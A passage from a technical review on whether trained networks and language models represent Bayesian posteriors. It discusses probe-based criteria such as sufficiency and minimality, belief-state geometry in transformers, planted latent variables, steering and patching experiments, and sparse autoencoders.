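Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a network can pass the third-cue test without doing any inference in its hidden layer. The input spike counts already determine the posterior, so if the hidden layer just copies them, the later, trainable connections still receive all the information required to compute it. Kalburge and Lengyel call such a network a copycat. It combines three cues just as well, so crediting its hidden layer with the inference would be the readout fallacy. Orhan and Ma themselves had expected the width to be decodable from most networks, since even a few random projections of an input can preserve much of its information.

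Kalburge and Lengyel therefore add a second requirement. The posterior must be decodable from the layer (sufficiency), and input details that make no difference to the posterior must be gone (minimality). In the earlier example of the rustle and the glimpse, two populations produced 14 spike counts, but the posterior depended only on the total, 125, and the average preferred direction, 18 degrees. A layer that had reduced the counts to these two numbers would no longer show which population had fired more. Formally, the ideal representation **r** of an input **X** is

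$$\mathbf{r}^{\star} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{r}} I(\mathbf{X}; \mathbf{r}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(z; \mathbf{X} \mid \mathbf{r}) \le \alpha$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and *z* is the quantity to infer. The constraint says that someone who knows **r** could learn almost nothing more about *z* from the input. Among the representations that satisfy it, the best one retains the least about the input.

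Mutual information is hard to estimate in neural networks and doesn't reflect the format of the information. Kalburge and Lengyel instead measure the performance of trained probes, a method they call the functional information bottleneck. They train one nonlinear probe to recover the posterior and another to reconstruct the input. They use a linear probe to test whether the posterior is also easy to read.

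The strong version of the criterion requires the layer to have discarded the irrelevant detail. The weak version allows the detail to remain if a linear readout can extract the posterior while ignoring it. Kalburge and Lengyel apply both versions to particular layers or groups of neurons, not to a whole brain, because the retina has to preserve details that later areas discard.

### What the probes found

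The main experiments reused two of Orhan and Ma's tasks. In both, the input came from two populations of 50 Poisson neurons with independently varying gains, and the network had 200 hidden units. In cue combination, both populations responded to the same stimulus, and the network had to estimate it. In coordinate transformation, they responded to different stimuli, and the network had to estimate the sum. The brain faces this problem when it works out where an object is relative to the head by adding the direction of the eyes to the object's position relative to the eyes.

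A third task was Kalman filtering. A hidden value drifted over 40 time steps, and a recurrent network with 13 units received a noisy measurement of it at each step. The noise level stayed constant within a trial but changed between trials, and the network had to infer it.

Kalburge and Lengyel compared the trained networks with two benchmarks. One, the copycat, preserved the input, or the last 13 measurements in the filtering task. The other was an ideal probabilistic population code (PPC), which they built directly from the true posterior.

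| Task | Posterior decodable? | Irrelevant input detail gone? | Posterior linearly readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | Yes | No, about as much remained as in the copycat | Yes, but also in the copycat |
| Coordinate transformation | Yes | No, about as much remained as in the copycat | Better than in the copycat, worse than in the PPC |
| Kalman filtering | Less well than in either benchmark | Partly, especially for older measurements | Little sign of it |

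None of the networks met the strong criterion. The recurrent network's failure was the most surprising, because it estimated the hidden value accurately. As training continued, its posterior became harder to decode and its activity carried more information about the inputs. Reducing the network to five units did not help.

Kalburge and Lengyel trained cue-combination networks only on low gains and tested them on higher ones. The posterior was easy to decode early in training, but the networks later lost information about its width. By the end, they resembled an observer who knows the posterior's mean on every trial but always assumes the same variance.

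These results are strong evidence that accurate estimates do not guarantee a compact representation of the posterior. They are weaker evidence about what networks do when a task rewards them for tracking uncertainty. The feedforward networks had twice as many hidden units as inputs, so they did not need to compress anything. Kalburge and Lengyel addressed this by shrinking the hidden layer in cue combination to as few as six units. By their count, four numbers are enough to specify the posterior, but performance fell considerably, so training had failed to find a compact code even when one would have helped.

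The filtering task also required little knowledge of uncertainty. With the task's parameters, an ideal filter that knows the noise level eventually gives each new measurement a weight of 0.71 on the cleanest trials and 0.38 on the noisiest. A simpler filter that always uses a weight of 0.5 has a typical error less than 3% larger, averaged over the five noise levels. In Orhan and Ma's version, the gain changed at every step and over a tenfold range, so tracking reliability is more useful.

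### Networks trained for reward

Other recurrent networks do become more informative about the posterior as they learn. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) simulated an experiment in which mice smelled an odour and usually received a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. They trained networks of 50 units only to predict future reward, then used a linear decoder to estimate the belief state, a distribution over 25 hidden states, from the networks' activity. In a version of the task that omitted 10% of rewards, the decoder explained 67% of the variance in beliefs after training, up from 41% before.

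Without the untrained networks as a control, all of the 67% would seem to come from learning. Even the increase with training may not be specific to uncertainty. The figure still rose from 38% to 61% in a version where every odour led to a reward, so the observations always showed whether the mouse was waiting for an odour or a reward. Much of what the networks learned may have been how to keep time. Hennig and colleagues also found that small networks could predict reward well without resembling beliefs as closely.

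Their decoder did not test whether the networks had discarded anything. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) came closer in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. They trained recurrent networks to choose actions in simulated environments. In one, a hiker had to find the top of a mountain from noisy altitude readings alone. They then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the hidden states became more informative about the hiker's position and less informative about the beliefs an ideal observer would hold about the irrelevant variables.

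Minimality requires this kind of selective forgetting, but the forgetting was incomplete. In a maze task with four irrelevant variables, the hidden states still contained more information about those variables than about the relevant ones. Lambrechts and colleagues estimated mutual information directly, so their results do not show whether a simple reader could use the beliefs.

### Who supplied the prior?

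A decoded posterior can also mislead because the decoder may have added the prior. Kuo and Walker show that an experiment with a single prior cannot reveal whether this has happened. If the prior never changes, a decoder can learn it during training and combine it with a likelihood it reads from the neurons.

They propose using two contexts with different priors. Suppose that in summer the keeper's visitors are 60% cats, 30% hares and 10% foxes, and in winter they are 30% cats, 10% hares and 60% foxes. After a glimpse of a reddish coat, the probability of a fox should be 0.30 in summer and 0.84 in winter. The two seasons are equally common, and the decoder isn't given the season. If the population has a likelihood code, the decoder's best estimate after that glimpse is 0.67 in both seasons. With a posterior code, it could give the correct probability in each season.

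Kuo and Walker choose the two priors to maximize the information gap, their term for the expected difference in performance between a likelihood decoder and a posterior decoder. If the priors are too similar, they produce almost the same posteriors, and if they are too different, few stimuli occur in both contexts. Each of Kalburge and Lengyel's tasks used a single prior over the stimulus, so their posterior probes could not show whether the network represented the likelihood or the posterior.

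### Any source of uncertainty, any use

Lippl and colleagues propose two tests of whether a population represents uncertainty. The first is source invariance. A population that seems to represent uncertainty about a car's speed may instead represent darkness, which makes the speed uncertain. If it represents uncertainty, rain and darkness should produce similar activity whenever they make the speed equally uncertain. A researcher can check this by training a decoder on trials where darkness causes the uncertainty and then using it on trials where rain does. The second is specificity, which means that uncertainty about the car's speed should be separable from uncertainty about its distance.

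Minimality is stricter because it rules out all irrelevant detail, including detail the researcher did not think to vary. Lippl and colleagues treat invariance as a matter of degree and expect that the same neurons may represent both uncertainty and its causes.

The second test is probabilistic transfer. Almost any behaviour on one task counts as Bayesian under a suitable choice of prior and likelihood. Lippl and colleagues therefore infer the subject's model of the world from the first task, then predict how the subject will behave under uncertainty in a second task.

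Suppose that, on clear days only, the keeper has learned the costs of shutting the hen-house and of leaving it open. At dusk, with the costs used earlier, the keeper should shut it if the probability of a fox is 0.3 and leave it open if the probability is 0.1. A keeper who gets both choices right at the first attempt has combined the known costs with probabilities. A keeper who had only learned to shut the door in poor light would get the second choice wrong.

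Lippl and colleagues do not accept cue combination as a test of this kind, because adding log probabilities gives the same answer as adding two scores that have nothing to do with probability. They look instead for computations such as taking an expected value, as the keeper does here. By this standard, Orhan and Ma's third-cue test would not show that a representation is probabilistic even if copying were impossible.

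Whether a layer passes the transfer test depends on its format and on the reader. The three-neuron distributed distributional code (DDC) described earlier passes with a linear reader. A linear reader trained only on cases where the animal is certain still gives the correct expected cost of 1.5 when the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A linear PPC would need a nonlinear reader because its activity represents log probabilities.

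Neither minimality nor source invariance shows that a network uses its posterior. Walker and colleagues make use a separate requirement, which they call functionality, in addition to three that concern only how activity relates to uncertainty. In Kalburge and Lengyel's feedforward networks, the hidden layer fed only a single output neuron, which reported an estimate. The hidden layer could therefore have encoded the posterior's width perfectly without the network using it.

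### Must everything else be gone?

The obvious objection to the strong criterion is that extra information is often useful, so a network should discard everything but the posterior only if it will never need the rest. A keeper who remembered only "cat 0.6, fox 0.3, hare 0.1" could not later say how long the animal's tail was. Similarly, a transformer might track a belief state and still need the exact words of a passage to quote it.

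Kalburge and Lengyel accept this and respond with the weak version, which allows a layer to mix the posterior with the original input if a linear reader can isolate the posterior. But the weak version cannot always distinguish inference from copying. In cue combination, the log posterior is already a weighted sum of the input spike counts, so a network that only copies its input passes. The weak version is more informative in coordinate transformation, where a linear reader cannot recover the posterior from the input as accurately.

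It therefore helps to ask whether a layer makes the posterior easier to read than it was in the input, and whether training is responsible. The coordinate-transformation networks do make the posterior easier to read, but not because of training. The gap between the linear and nonlinear probes was no smaller after training than before, so a random nonlinear layer apparently made the posterior just as readable.

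The strong criterion would also exclude some codes its authors would presumably want to include. In the classic PPC, one population adds the spikes from two others. The sum no longer shows which population each spike came from, but it still contains random variation in the spike counts that doesn't affect the posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel's PPC benchmark avoids this problem because they built it from the exact posterior, without spiking noise.

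The probes also test only for the ideal observer's posterior. Lippl and colleagues argue that a system can reason probabilistically from false assumptions, and such a system would score badly on them.

### What a sparse overlap code discards

A code with few active units has to discard a great deal, but whether it meets the strong criterion depends on what it discards.

*Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (Dasgupta and Tosh, 2020) analyses a simple version based on the fly's sense of smell. Signals from about 50 types of odour receptor spread through seemingly random connections to about 2,000 cells, and inhibition silences all but the most active 5%. The model replaces this inhibition with k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k most active cells. Multiplying the whole input by any positive number doesn't change which cells win, so the code loses the input's overall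 strength.

In a PPC, the overall strength of the input activity determines the width of the posterior. If every input neuron fires at a quarter of its previous rate, the posterior should widen, but the same units in the sparse code still have the largest average responses and win. The spike counts will be more irregular, which may change some of the winners, but a reader who sees only one code cannot easily distinguish this effect from a change in the stimulus.

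The code can also preserve detail that is irrelevant to the posterior. Dasgupta and Tosh prove that, with enough units, a linear reader can recover any smooth function of the input apart from its overall strength. Such a code is close to a copycat that has lost the gain. But it may need an impractical number of units. Halving the guaranteed error requires four times as many for a three-dimensional input and more than 500 trillion times as many for a 50-dimensional one. A real sparse code may therefore lose detail too, but nothing in the rule makes it lose the irrelevant detail specifically.

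They also study a variant, introduced to handle data with simple underlying structure, in which each unit has its own fixed threshold. They assume that all inputs have the same strength. If strength varied, a stronger input would usually push more units over their thresholds. The number of active units could then indicate confidence, as it did in Orhan and Ma's networks, though in the opposite direction.

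Sparsey's algorithm is more selective because its weights reflect stored items. The table applies the double criterion to the field of 24 modules from Rinkus's main simulation, assuming that all pixels are equally, but not perfectly, reliable and that the stored patterns share no pixels.

| Change | Effect on the correct posterior | Effect on the active code |
|---|---|---|
| Only five of the fox's 12 pixels are visible | Less certain | None |
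| A different five of the fox's pixels are visible | None | None |
| Foxes become more common | Fox more probable | None |
| The same ambiguous input appears again | None | About ten of the 24 winners change |

The code succeeds on the second row because it doesn't depend on which part of the fox is visible, which is a modest form of source invariance. The first and third rows show weaknesses discussed in earlier sections, and because of them the code is not sufficient. It is not minimal either, because the random draw in the last row adds variation unrelated to the evidence.

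Kalburge and Lengyel's probes could measure how serious these failures are. An experimenter would store a set of patterns, generate each test input by flipping pixels in one of them, and vary the flip rate and the frequency of each pattern between trials. The posterior probe should perform best when both are fixed, because it could learn the fixed values during training and use them to compute the posterior. If its performance dropped sharply when the flip rate and frequencies varied, the field would be representing similarity, which the probe had been converting into probability.

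## Do language models carry posteriors in their activations?

The last step of a language model already has the format of a probabilistic population code (PPC). The model takes the dot product of its final hidden vector **x** with a learned weight vector for each token, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. *FishBack* (2026) gives the log probability of token *y* as

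$$\log p(y \mid \mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}_y \cdot \mathbf{x} - A(\mathbf{x})$$

where $A(\mathbf{x})$ is the same for every token and only makes the probabilities add up to one. In the linear readout of a PPC, the spike counts **r** take the place of **x**, and the kernel $\mathbf{h}(s)$ takes the place of $\mathbf{w}_y$. If the scores for "cat", "fox" and "hare" are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, and all other tokens have negligible scores, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

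The likelihoods match too. According to *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), training a model to predict the next token also fits a distribution to the hidden vectors that precede each token:

$$\log p(\mathbf{x} \mid y) = \mathbf{w}_y \cdot \mathbf{x} - C(y) + \log \nu(\mathbf{x})$$

The formula for Poisson spike counts has the same three parts: a term linear in the activity, a term that depends only on the stimulus, and a term that depends only on the activity. This form is exact for real hidden vectors only if the model's predictions are perfect. Spike counts vary because neurons are noisy, whereas the vectors that precede "fox" vary because many different texts can lead up to that word.

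### Tokens are not hypotheses

This exact parallel gives a distribution over the next token, which is not a distribution over hypotheses about the world. Even when the next word names the animal, its probability reflects what a writer would put. Some of the fox's share may go to "vixen" or to "reddish". Usually the next word names nothing of interest, and the hypotheses affect it only indirectly. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, write the next-token probability as a sum over the possible states *z* of the world:

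$$p(x_{t+1} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_z p(x_{t+1} \mid z, \text{text})\; p(z \mid \text{text})$$

The second factor is the posterior, and different posteriors can give the same sum. Suppose the next word is either "ran" or "crept", and "ran" has a probability of 0.5 for a cat and 0.9 for a fox or a hare. The hen-keeper's posteriors A (cat 0.6, fox 0.3, hare 0.1) and C (cat 0.6, fox 0.1, hare 0.3) both give "ran" a probability of 0.66, although the hen-keeper should shut the hen-house under A and leave it open under C.

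*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a language model's next-token probabilities determine its final hidden vector up to a linear transformation. Two posteriors over the world that lead to exactly the same probabilities for every token therefore also lead to the same final vector. If the model represents any difference between them, it must do so in an earlier layer.

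### Updating a belief state by hand

Researchers looking for such a posterior need text whose hidden causes they know. They usually generate it with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. The belief state is the posterior over the hidden states, given the tokens so far.

Suppose the keeper listens to the garden once a minute. A fox is either there or not, and this changes from one minute to the next with probability 0.1. With a fox in the garden, the keeper hears a rustle 80% of the time and silence otherwise. Without one, the keeper hears a rustle 20% of the time. The keeper hears two tokens, first "rustle" and then "silence".

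| Step | Fox | No fox |
|---|---|---|
| Before any token | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After "rustle" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A minute later | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| After "silence" | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| A minute later | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Each token updates the two probabilities by Bayes' rule, and then, each minute, a tenth of each probability moves to the other state. For instance, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the tokens had come in the opposite order, the final probability of a fox would be 0.57 instead of 0.43, so the number of rustles alone does not determine it.

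Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write both steps as a single update:

$$\boldsymbol{\eta}' = \frac{\boldsymbol{\eta}\, T^{(x)}}{\boldsymbol{\eta}\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ is the row of current probabilities, and entry *i*, *j* of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting token *x* and moving to state *j*, starting from state *i*. The denominator is the probability of the token.

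With two hidden states, every possible belief is a point on a line. With three, it is a point in a triangle, and the points an observer can reach may form an intricate pattern. The arrangement of reachable points is called the belief-state geometry.

### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens, whose belief states form a fractal in the triangle of possible probabilities for the three hidden states. They used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the last layer's 64-dimensional residual stream, and a two-dimensional projection reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared in the 80% of inputs held out of the regression. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

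In this process, similar beliefs lead to similar next-token predictions, so the fractal might reflect only the predictions. In a simpler process from the same paper, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, different beliefs can lead to the same next-token prediction. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random bit is next. One who sees 1 then 0 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 is next. Both give the next token even odds, but for the token after that, the first observer is certain of a 0, while the second gives a 1 a probability of 0.75.

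The researchers therefore trained another transformer on a process with 36 distinct belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. The last layer no longer contained the full geometry, as expected from the limit on final vectors, but the residual streams of all the layers combined did. Distances between the decoded points matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the fraction of variance a fit explains), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This is the clearest evidence that next-token training can produce representations of more than the next-token prediction.

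With many hidden variables, a joint belief state soon becomes too large to represent. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five independent processes and combined their outputs into a single token, so nothing in the training data marked the five parts. Each process had three hidden dimensions. A joint belief state needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate belief states need ten in total. After training, 11 dimensions of the residual stream held 95% of the variance, and the subspaces for the different processes were close to orthogonal. The residual stream had room for many more dimensions, and wider networks gave similar results.

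They then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who doesn't know which tokens are genuine should have correlated beliefs about the five processes, and keeping a separate belief about each process loses those correlations. Separate circuits for the species and the place of the keeper's visitor lose correlations in the same way. The transformers still settled on about ten dimensions first. They stayed near ten when 20% of the tokens were random, and slowly came to use more dimensions when there was more noise.

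### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

The tokens in these experiments had no meaning apart from the hidden process. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used ordinary prose instead, written by a teacher model, Gemma-2-2B. Jerpelea steered the model by adding a chosen direction to its residual stream as it produced each token. The eight directions came from a sparse autoencoder, and Jerpelea picked ones that were nearly orthogonal, didn't occur together in natural text and were hard for a reader to notice.

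The active direction was the hidden state. It stayed the same from one token to the next with probability 0.95, and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring of eight. A state therefore lasted about 20 tokens. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each and trained a student transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on the text alone.

The design also allowed an exact posterior. Jerpelea recomputed the teacher's memory of the context at every step, so that earlier steering could affect the next token only through the visible text. An optimal observer that knows the ring and the teacher can then compute how probable each token would be under all eight directions and apply Bayes' rule:

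$$b_t(j) \propto \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\; T_{ij}\; p_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, j)$$

Jerpelea fitted a linear probe from the student's hidden vectors to this posterior on 4,000 new documents and tested it on 1,000 more.

| Measure | Ring student | Student trained with random jumps | Optimal observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² for the posterior, best layer | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1 (by definition) |
| Accuracy in naming the current state | 0.577 | 0.52 | 0.762 |

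Random guessing would identify the state correctly 12.5% of the time, so the student had learned a lot about a variable that was never labeled for it. Even the optimal observer is wrong about a quarter of the time, because each token provides only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). Another control student, trained on unsteered text, had a low R² but still identified the state at better than chance, probably because the eight directions correspond to features of normal prose.

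The student trained with random jumps is the most informative comparison. Its training text used the same eight directions for equally long stretches, but each change could lead to any of the other seven states, so there was no ring to learn. It still came within 0.08 of the ring student's R² on the same test documents. Most of the probe's success therefore requires only recognising the current direction from the last few dozen tokens, not knowing which state tends to follow which. This control doesn't remove all the dynamics, since its student could still learn that states persist.

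Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to the ring. A further test supports this, since the two students performed equally well before the first change of state in a document, when knowing the ring is no help. Knowing it should help considerably after a change, because narrowing the next state from seven candidates to two provides log 3.5, or 1.25 nats, of information, as much as 12 to 25 tokens of evidence. Another useful benchmark would be an observer that applies Bayes' rule but assumes random jumps, since its R² would show how much of the ring's value the student had captured.

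Jerpelea also averaged the student's hidden vectors for each state, using only text from before the first change so that no previous state could affect the averages. In one plane, the eight averages lay roughly on a circle. The true order of the ring fitted them better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, but it did not fit unusually well for either control student. The student had thus learned similar vectors for states that follow each other.

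All of this evidence is correlational and comes from one chain and one teacher. Jerpelea also points out that planting a variable shows that transformers pick up such structure when it is present, but not that natural language has it.

### Sign in one place, count in another

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, traced how a posterior arises inside a network and tested whether the network uses it. They trained 45 transformers, each with only 4,051 parameters, on groups of three tokens in random order, one for a cause and two for its effects. In the keeper's terms, the presence or absence of a fox affects both the dog and the hens, and each of these signs is correct with probability, say, 0.8. The network is given one or two signs and has to predict the rest of the group.

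One sign of a fox should give log odds of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Two signs that agree should double this, and two that disagree should cancel out. The researchers found a direction in the residual stream that tracks the evidence, but just after the attention step, the activation along this direction takes only three values.

| Signs seen | Correct log odds of a fox | Correct probability | Value along the belief direction |
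|---|---|---|---|
| One for a fox | 1.39 | 0.80 | Positive |
| Two for a fox | 2.77 | 0.94 | Positive, no larger than for one |
| One for, one against | 0 | 0.50 | Zero |

The count is missing because attention averages the two tokens instead of adding them. The final normalisation, which divides the vector by its overall size before the readout, restores most of it. Each token's vector also has a component that identifies the token's variable, such as the dog or the hens. When attention averages two signs, these components partly cancel and the vector shrinks. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which makes the belief component larger and raises the log odds towards the correct value.

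In one set of tokens, the networks never had to predict the cause after seeing both signs. They still combined the two signs in the right direction, but the vector shrank only 67% as much as usual and the log odds less than doubled.

To test whether the network uses the belief direction, Mohammadpour and Franke pushed the residual stream along it and measured how two predictions changed. If the probability of a fox is 0.8, the second sign should point to a fox with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The two predictions changed together as Bayes' rule requires, over the whole range of pushes. So the network uses this direction as a posterior over the cause, the strongest of the three senses in which activity can represent a posterior.

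The strength of the evidence was in the length of the whole vector, so a linear probe on the belief direction alone would have suggested that the network keeps only a best guess. Here a shorter vector means more certainty, whereas in a PPC higher total activity does.

### Pretrained models

Large models trained on ordinary text can also predict sequences from hidden Markov models that are new to them, using only the context in the prompt. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on sequences from 75 such processes. With enough context, the predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knows the process. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear probe could recover the exact posterior of a three-state process almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards when given 243 of the 2,048 dimensions.

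The researchers then patched the activations, replacing part of the hidden vector from one sequence with the corresponding part from another. If the model uses the posterior at that point, its prediction should shift to fit the second sequence. In later layers it did, even when they made only the smallest change that would alter the probe's output. In the first three layers, for a process with slow changes and noisy tokens, replacing the entire vector did not shift the prediction this way, although the probe worked well there. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the posterior was also easy to decode but patching failed altogether. In these cases the network doesn't use the posterior that researchers can decode, at least not from the place they patched.

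Dai and colleagues also compared the exact posterior with the intermediate results of simpler algorithms. The best causal match across processes was a predictor that uses only the last few tokens, with weights the model estimates from the prompt. They conclude that the models approximate the ideal observer with a short window rather than updating optimally.

In the keeper's garden, a network that tracks the posterior is hard to distinguish from one that only remembers recent tokens. Starting from even odds, the probability of a fox is 0.87 after four rustles in a row, and it stays at 0.87 however many more follow. If a long silence came before the four rustles, it is 0.86. The last four tokens therefore give nearly the correct belief state, so a probe trained on the exact posterior would succeed on either network. This is a version of the copying problem, and it also applies to the small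 transformers. The two kinds of network are easier to distinguish on processes that change more slowly and provide weaker evidence.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution. The hidden vectors traced a smooth curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and they traced another curve as the standard deviation varied.

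Linear probes identified the mean with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 did worse on means further from those values. Reading out the mean therefore requires a different direction for each part of the range, as with the human brain scans in which most voxels responded most strongly to intermediate probabilities. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 halfway through a list, the predicted mean followed quickly, while the predicted spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

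Sarfati and colleagues describe the curves as posteriors over the mean and the spread, but they measured something closer to a pair of estimates. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer knows the mean to within about 10, and this remaining uncertainty raises the standard deviation of its prediction for the next number only from 100 to 100.5. Vectors that follow the predicted distribution could omit that uncertainty. The wide predictions just after the jump are better evidence of uncertainty about the mean.

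Their steering experiment also tests whether the output is log-linear. They moved last-layer vectors for a mean of 300 halfway towards those for 700. In an exact log-linear code, this would average the log probabilities. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the result would be a normal distribution with the same spread, centred on 500. The predictions were much too wide. Either the model's log probabilities depart from those of a normal distribution, perhaps in the tails, or the normalisation before the readout distorts the midpoint. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to 100.

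Other studies of trained models have decoded less than a full distribution. Kamel and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 on poker hands and probed it for a player's chance of winning. A nonlinear probe's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.59, which leaves about two thirds of the variance unexplained. The correlation was highest in the earliest layers, where the probe itself may have calculated the odds from the visible cards.

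In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b work out which of four buttons was biased towards red. Linear probes recovered its choice in each round with an R² above 0.8. In one example game, the evidence shifted from button C to button A around round 11. With long reasoning, the hidden vectors moved to the region for A by round 14, but with short reasoning they stayed near C. The researchers took these vectors from the last five tokens of the written reasoning, which may already have named the button.

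### Entropy and surprise

Entropy is the most convenient confidence value for a language model, because anyone with the output probabilities can compute it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for it inside Llama-3.1-70B. They grouped hidden vectors from layer 21 by the entropy of the next prediction and averaged each group. They did the same for surprise, the negative log probability the model had given the token it had just read. Both sets of averages formed an ordered curve.

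Steering the model along the entropy curve hardly changed the entropy of its output, whereas steering towards higher surprise raised that entropy and steering towards lower surprise reduced it. The trace of entropy in the activations is therefore mostly a by-product, while the trace of surprise affects how confidently the model continues. This makes sense for an observer who treats an unexpected token as a sign that its picture of the situation may be wrong.

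Output entropy is a poor measure of uncertainty about the world. G. and Lindsey found it to be three to four times lower when models trained as assistants continued their own text than when they read text from elsewhere. Entropy can be low because one phrasing of an answer is much more likely than the others, even if the answer is factually wrong. It can also be high because a story could continue in many ways, even if the model is confident that the animal in it was a fox.

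In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) related entropy to the path that the hidden vectors take from token to token. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, entropy was higher after the path turned sharply. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variance. Small changes to the hidden vectors that altered the path's curvature shifted the entropy, while changes in unrelated directions did not.

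*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe can also recover a different quantity, the average log probability per token of the text so far. The probability of the whole text is the denominator in Bayes' rule, so it measures how well the hypotheses together explain the evidence but not which of them is right.

### Which grades, and which kind of code?

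The findings cover three of the four grades of content, with very uneven evidence that the networks use what the probes find.

| Grade | What researchers decoded | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Choice of button (Guiomar and colleagues) | Correlation only |
| Confidence value | Chance of winning at poker (Kamel and colleagues) | Correlation only |
| Confidence value | Entropy of the next token (G. and Lindsey) | Steering has little effect |
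| Confidence value | Surprise at the last token (G. and Lindsey) | Steering changes output entropy |
| Likelihood ranking | Not tested separately | None |
| Normalised posterior | Belief states of artificial processes (Shai and colleagues, 2024 and 2026) | Correlation only |
| Normalised posterior | Planted variable (Jerpelea) | Correlation only |
| Normalised posterior | Hidden Markov models in prompts (Dai and colleagues) | Patching works in some layers and models |
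| Normalised posterior | Log odds of a two-valued cause (Mohammadpour and Franke) | Interventions follow Bayes' rule |

Jerpelea's probe may rank the less probable states incorrectly despite its R² of 0.49. When the posterior is concentrated on one state, a probe that found only that state would already account for much of the variance. One could settle this with Jerpelea's data by comparing the probe's ranking of the other seven states with their ranking in the exact posterior.

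The decoded codes are dense within their subspaces and mostly linear, although the linear readout of the means in Llama works only locally. A belief about three hidden states occupies two directions of the residual stream. Graded activity along those directions specifies the probabilities, and similar beliefs have similar vectors.

The codes differ in format. The probes for belief states recover probabilities from a weighted sum of activations, as in a distributed distributional code (DDC), while the output layer and the belief direction of Mohammadpour and Franke are linear in log probabilities, as in a PPC. This division suits the computation, since predicting a token from several hypotheses involves adding probabilities, while softmax takes logarithms as input. Haefner and colleagues suggested a similar division between stages of processing in the brain. But the evidence for this division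 in transformers is still weak, because probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 are almost a linear function of their log odds, so a probe fitted to one will do nearly as well on the other.

None of these studies found a sparse overlap code like Sparsey's. Their methods would probably have missed one, because a linear probe finds directions and doesn't measure how many units are active. The closest match is the ring in Jerpelea's student model, where dot products between the average vectors rank the states by how closely they are connected. That ranking doesn't change with the strength of the evidence, and neither do the overlaps between Sparsey's stored codes.

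## What happens to uncertainty when activations are read through a sparse dictionary?

Researchers use probes to find directions in the raw hidden vector. Many instead read the vector through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents it as a short list of active features. Any probabilities in the vector can be read from these features only if the SAE preserves them.

### The dictionary and the top-k rule

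The encoder of an SAE turns the activation vector **x** into a longer vector **z** of feature sizes, most of them zero. The decoder then adds up one learned direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ for each active feature:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets low scores to zero, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. In the standard version, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, training minimises the average of

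$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

This is nearly the objective of Olshausen and Field's sparse coding of images, which adds a reconstruction error to a penalty that pushes most sizes to zero. The main difference is that an SAE learns an encoder that estimates all the sizes in one step, instead of solving a new minimisation problem for every input.

A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the *k* highest scores. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that also sets any negative score among those *k* to zero. With scores of 2.1, 0.4, −0.3 and 1.5, a *k* of 4 therefore gives only three active features.

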